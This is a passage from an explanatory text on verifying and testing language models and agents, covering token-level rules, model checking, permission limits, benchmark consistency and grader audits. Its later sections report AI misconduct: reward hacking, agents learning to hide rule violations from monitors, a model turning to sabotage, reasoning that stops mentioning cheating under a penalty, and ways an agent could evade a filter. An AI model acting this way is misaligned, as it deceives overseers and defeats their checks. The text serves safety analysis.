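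The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. For an *agent*, a model that operates other software, an action can also be a *tool call*, such as a command to delete a file. The network usually stays fixed between releases, so the policy is frozen, but the provider can replace the network, and a proof about the old one would not cover the new one. For example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention that requests for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash began to go to its successor before they ran their tests.

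### Rules about the next token

A program can check a rule on all 3,355 rows of the gearbox table, but not on every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Neural network verifiers don't need to list the inputs, but they have handled only tiny *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The transformers in the 2025 verification contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than two million times as many. Marzari and colleagues list a method for transformers as sound but not complete, and as unsuitable for reinforcement learning policies without substantial reformulation.

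The rule would still be hard to write even with faster verifiers. For an image, $X$ can be a box that contains every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one. Texts have no such box, because two requests with the same meaning may share no words, and adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning. $Y$ is also hard to define. Instructions for making a poison consist of ordinary words, so a ban on such instructions is a sequence property, and someone has to define which sequences count.

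A few rules are precise enough to check, such as "never begin a tool call when no tools are available". The network cannot satisfy this rule alone, because its softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The program that picks tokens has to remove the forbidden token before choosing.

### Model checking short outputs

Engineers have an exact environment model for sequences of tokens, but not for a car. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. The only uncertainty is the random choice of token, and the network supplies the probability of each token. Text generation is therefore a Markov chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes this chain in PRISM's language so that a model checker can test PCTL formulas on outputs of limited size.

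The limits matter because the chain branches at every token. Suppose an engineer follows only the three most likely tokens at each of ten steps, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ finished texts. If those three tokens have a combined probability of 95% at every step, the finished texts have a combined probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the finished texts that break the rule have a combined probability of 0.1%, the true probability of a violation is between 0.1% and about 40.2%, and narrowing that range requires following more branches.

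Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, applied the method to a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. The model scored 100% on its test set but still gave some probability to plans that break a constraint. A program that samples tokens can produce these plans, although one that always takes the most likely token never does. For example, if a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5% at each of ten steps, sampling fails in 4.9% of runs. They also combined the results for many inputs to measure the share that met a requirement, which let them find the smallest amount of training data at which an ordering rule held across the whole population of inputs. This was possible because a process planner, unlike a chatbot, has a well-defined set of inputs.

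*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for harmful text, $P_{\ge p}(F\,\text{harmful})$, which states that the model eventually produces something harmful with probability at least $p$. The result depends on how text is labeled "harmful". If a classifier assigns the label and misses one harmful text in ten, the model checker will calculate the exact probability that the model produces text the classifier labels harmful, not the probability that it produces harmful text.

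The environment model is also exact only until the first tool call, because the next state then includes whatever the tool returns. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites and phone apps. Each agent sees a screenshot but not the state of the software behind it, so it must also use earlier screens and actions. To prove anything about a whole task, engineers would need a model of the website, and often of the people using it.

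### Rules in the surrounding software

Many requirements for an agent concern its effects on other systems, which pass through ordinary software. For example, if a company wants an agent never to refund more than $50 to a customer, engineers can route all refunds through a small program that keeps a total for each customer and rejects any request that would take the total above $50. As with a shield, they then need to prove only that this program is correct, and the proof holds for every prompt and every later version of the model.

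The proof also requires that the agent have no other way to reach the money. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on the computer that stores the totals, it may be able to reset them. Rules about what information the agent may reveal are even harder to enforce. A filter that searches outgoing emails for customer names will miss a name that the agent has translated or spelled backwards, so engineers who need a guarantee have to block outgoing email or keep the names away from the agent. No program of this kind can enforce "give correct medical advice", because it would have to determine which advice is correct.

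### High scores and consistent answers

Where nobody can prove a rule, developers test. *Humanity's First Exam* shows how far a high score can be from a claim about every case. Its 544 questions are easy to explain and need no expert knowledge. An example is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. If a model answered a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

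$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Multiplying this number across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. One wrong answer in six lowers the chance for that question to 5/15, or a third. A family with 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore scores 96% on a single try but 33% for consistency.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
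| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. That average was as high as it was because the errors were concentrated. If they had been spread evenly and independently, it would have been about 60%. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

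The families also test the proximity assumption. Each of the 12 best models had failures in some families, and in 61% to 85% of those families it failed on exactly one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Success on three versions of a question is therefore weak evidence of success on the fourth.

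These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final families. A perfect score would not have proved that a model never fails. Even if the 136 families were a random sample of a larger set, passing all of them would show, at 95% confidence, only that the model fails on fewer than about 2.2% of the families in that set.

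### Penalties that a learner can avoid

The convergence theorems for tables don't cover such networks, and even the behaviour that earns the most reward can be unsafe, as the gearbox's late downshift showed. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation.

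Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time when it obeys a rule and 90% of the time when it breaks the rule. Success is worth 1, the monitor catches 10% of violations and the penalty is 3. Obeying earns 0.5 on average, while breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so a learner that converges will break it. With a penalty of 5, breaking the rule earns 0.4, which is less than obeying earns. But if further training teaches the agent to hide violations, and the monitor catches 5% of them, breaking the rule earns 0.65, which is again more than obeying earns.

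Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to behave well in only one of them. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly real training follows these incentives. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could make such arguments quantitative.

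### Checking what the reward measures

The check on training data applies to language models better than the other three do. Developers have the tasks, the model's answers, the rewards and the *grader* (the program or model that assigned the rewards), so they can examine whether the grader rewarded what they intended.

Some graders reject good work. In the data that Yang and colleagues describe, each screen comes with one recorded action, and only that action earns a reward, although others may also be correct. To find a textbook in an online shop, for example, an agent could type in the search box or open the list of categories. GRPO, a common training method, samples several actions for the same screen and compares their rewards:

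$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of action $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. Training makes actions with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. If two of four samples use the search box, as in the recording, and the other two open the categories, which is also correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. $A_k$ is then about +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so training discourages opening the categories.

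Scores for single steps also become poor predictors of whether the agent completes real tasks. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues penalize the policy for moving away from its starting version and give less weight to unreliable negative updates. Their agents improved on every reported benchmark, but training also included new data and a different first stage, so the gains don't show how much these two changes helped.

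Even carefully written tasks can contain many faults. Before *Humanity's First Exam* was finalized, an audit removed 115 of the 251 question families that had passed the test with human volunteers. The reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task. The rate may be unusually high because the designers had selected questions that models failed, and correct answers are marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. After the audit, a second model reviewed the remaining answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% might be acceptable. The review didn't check for wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

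Accepted wrong answers matter more in training, because a model that finds one is rewarded for repeating it, which is called *reward hacking*. Hubinger (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research in which a model learned about such exploits from documents or prompts and then trained on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the experiment's own code. A faulty grader can therefore affect behaviour outside the task it grades, although here the researchers had told the model how to cheat.

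Developers can test a grader with several kinds of correct answers, deliberately wrong answers, and a sample of rewarded answers. If people check 300 randomly chosen rewarded answers and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the rate of cheating is below 1%. But an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 97% chance of not appearing in that sample. If each round of training doubled its odds, the exploit would appear in more than half of all answers after 14 rounds. One audit before training is not enough, because training changes which answers the grader receives.

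### A penalty on the wrong text

A grader can also receive text it was never meant to judge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

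Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, so anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought it was going well. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheating solutions, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

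In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning cheating.

Before training starts, developers could check whether the grader's score depends on the model's reasoning as well as its answer. They can give the grader the same answer twice with different reasoning and compare the scores. If the grader is deterministic, any difference reveals this fault, though equal scores on a few examples don't rule it out. Developers could also prove that the training software removes the reasoning before it calls the grader. This is a precise property of ordinary code, so the proof would not have to involve the language model's billions of parameters. Hiding the reasoning from the grader would keep it more useful for finding cheating, but would not stop the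 cheating.

### How much formal proof can cover

A sceptic can reasonably say that formal proof has little to offer for these models. The properties people care about most, such as honesty and harmlessness, have no exact definition. The networks are far too large for current verifiers, and their environment includes people, whom nobody can model accurately. Proofs about refund limits may also make managers too confident in everything else the model does.

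The opposing view is that proofs are still useful for the parts that have exact definitions. Engineers can prove that a system follows rules about permissions, spending limits and the inputs to a grader, and they can check short outputs from models with a narrow job. Such proofs may soon take much less work to produce because AI agents can now write long computer-checked proofs, though people would still have to decide what to prove.

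Each view is right about some systems, because the value of a proof depends on how much harm the permitted actions can do. If an agent can refund at most $50 per customer and serve at most 200 customers a day, the company can lose no more than $10,000 a day in refunds, however badly the model behaves. But if a model gives medical advice, the permitted action is writing text, so a permission check allows it to recommend a dangerous dose as well as a safe one.
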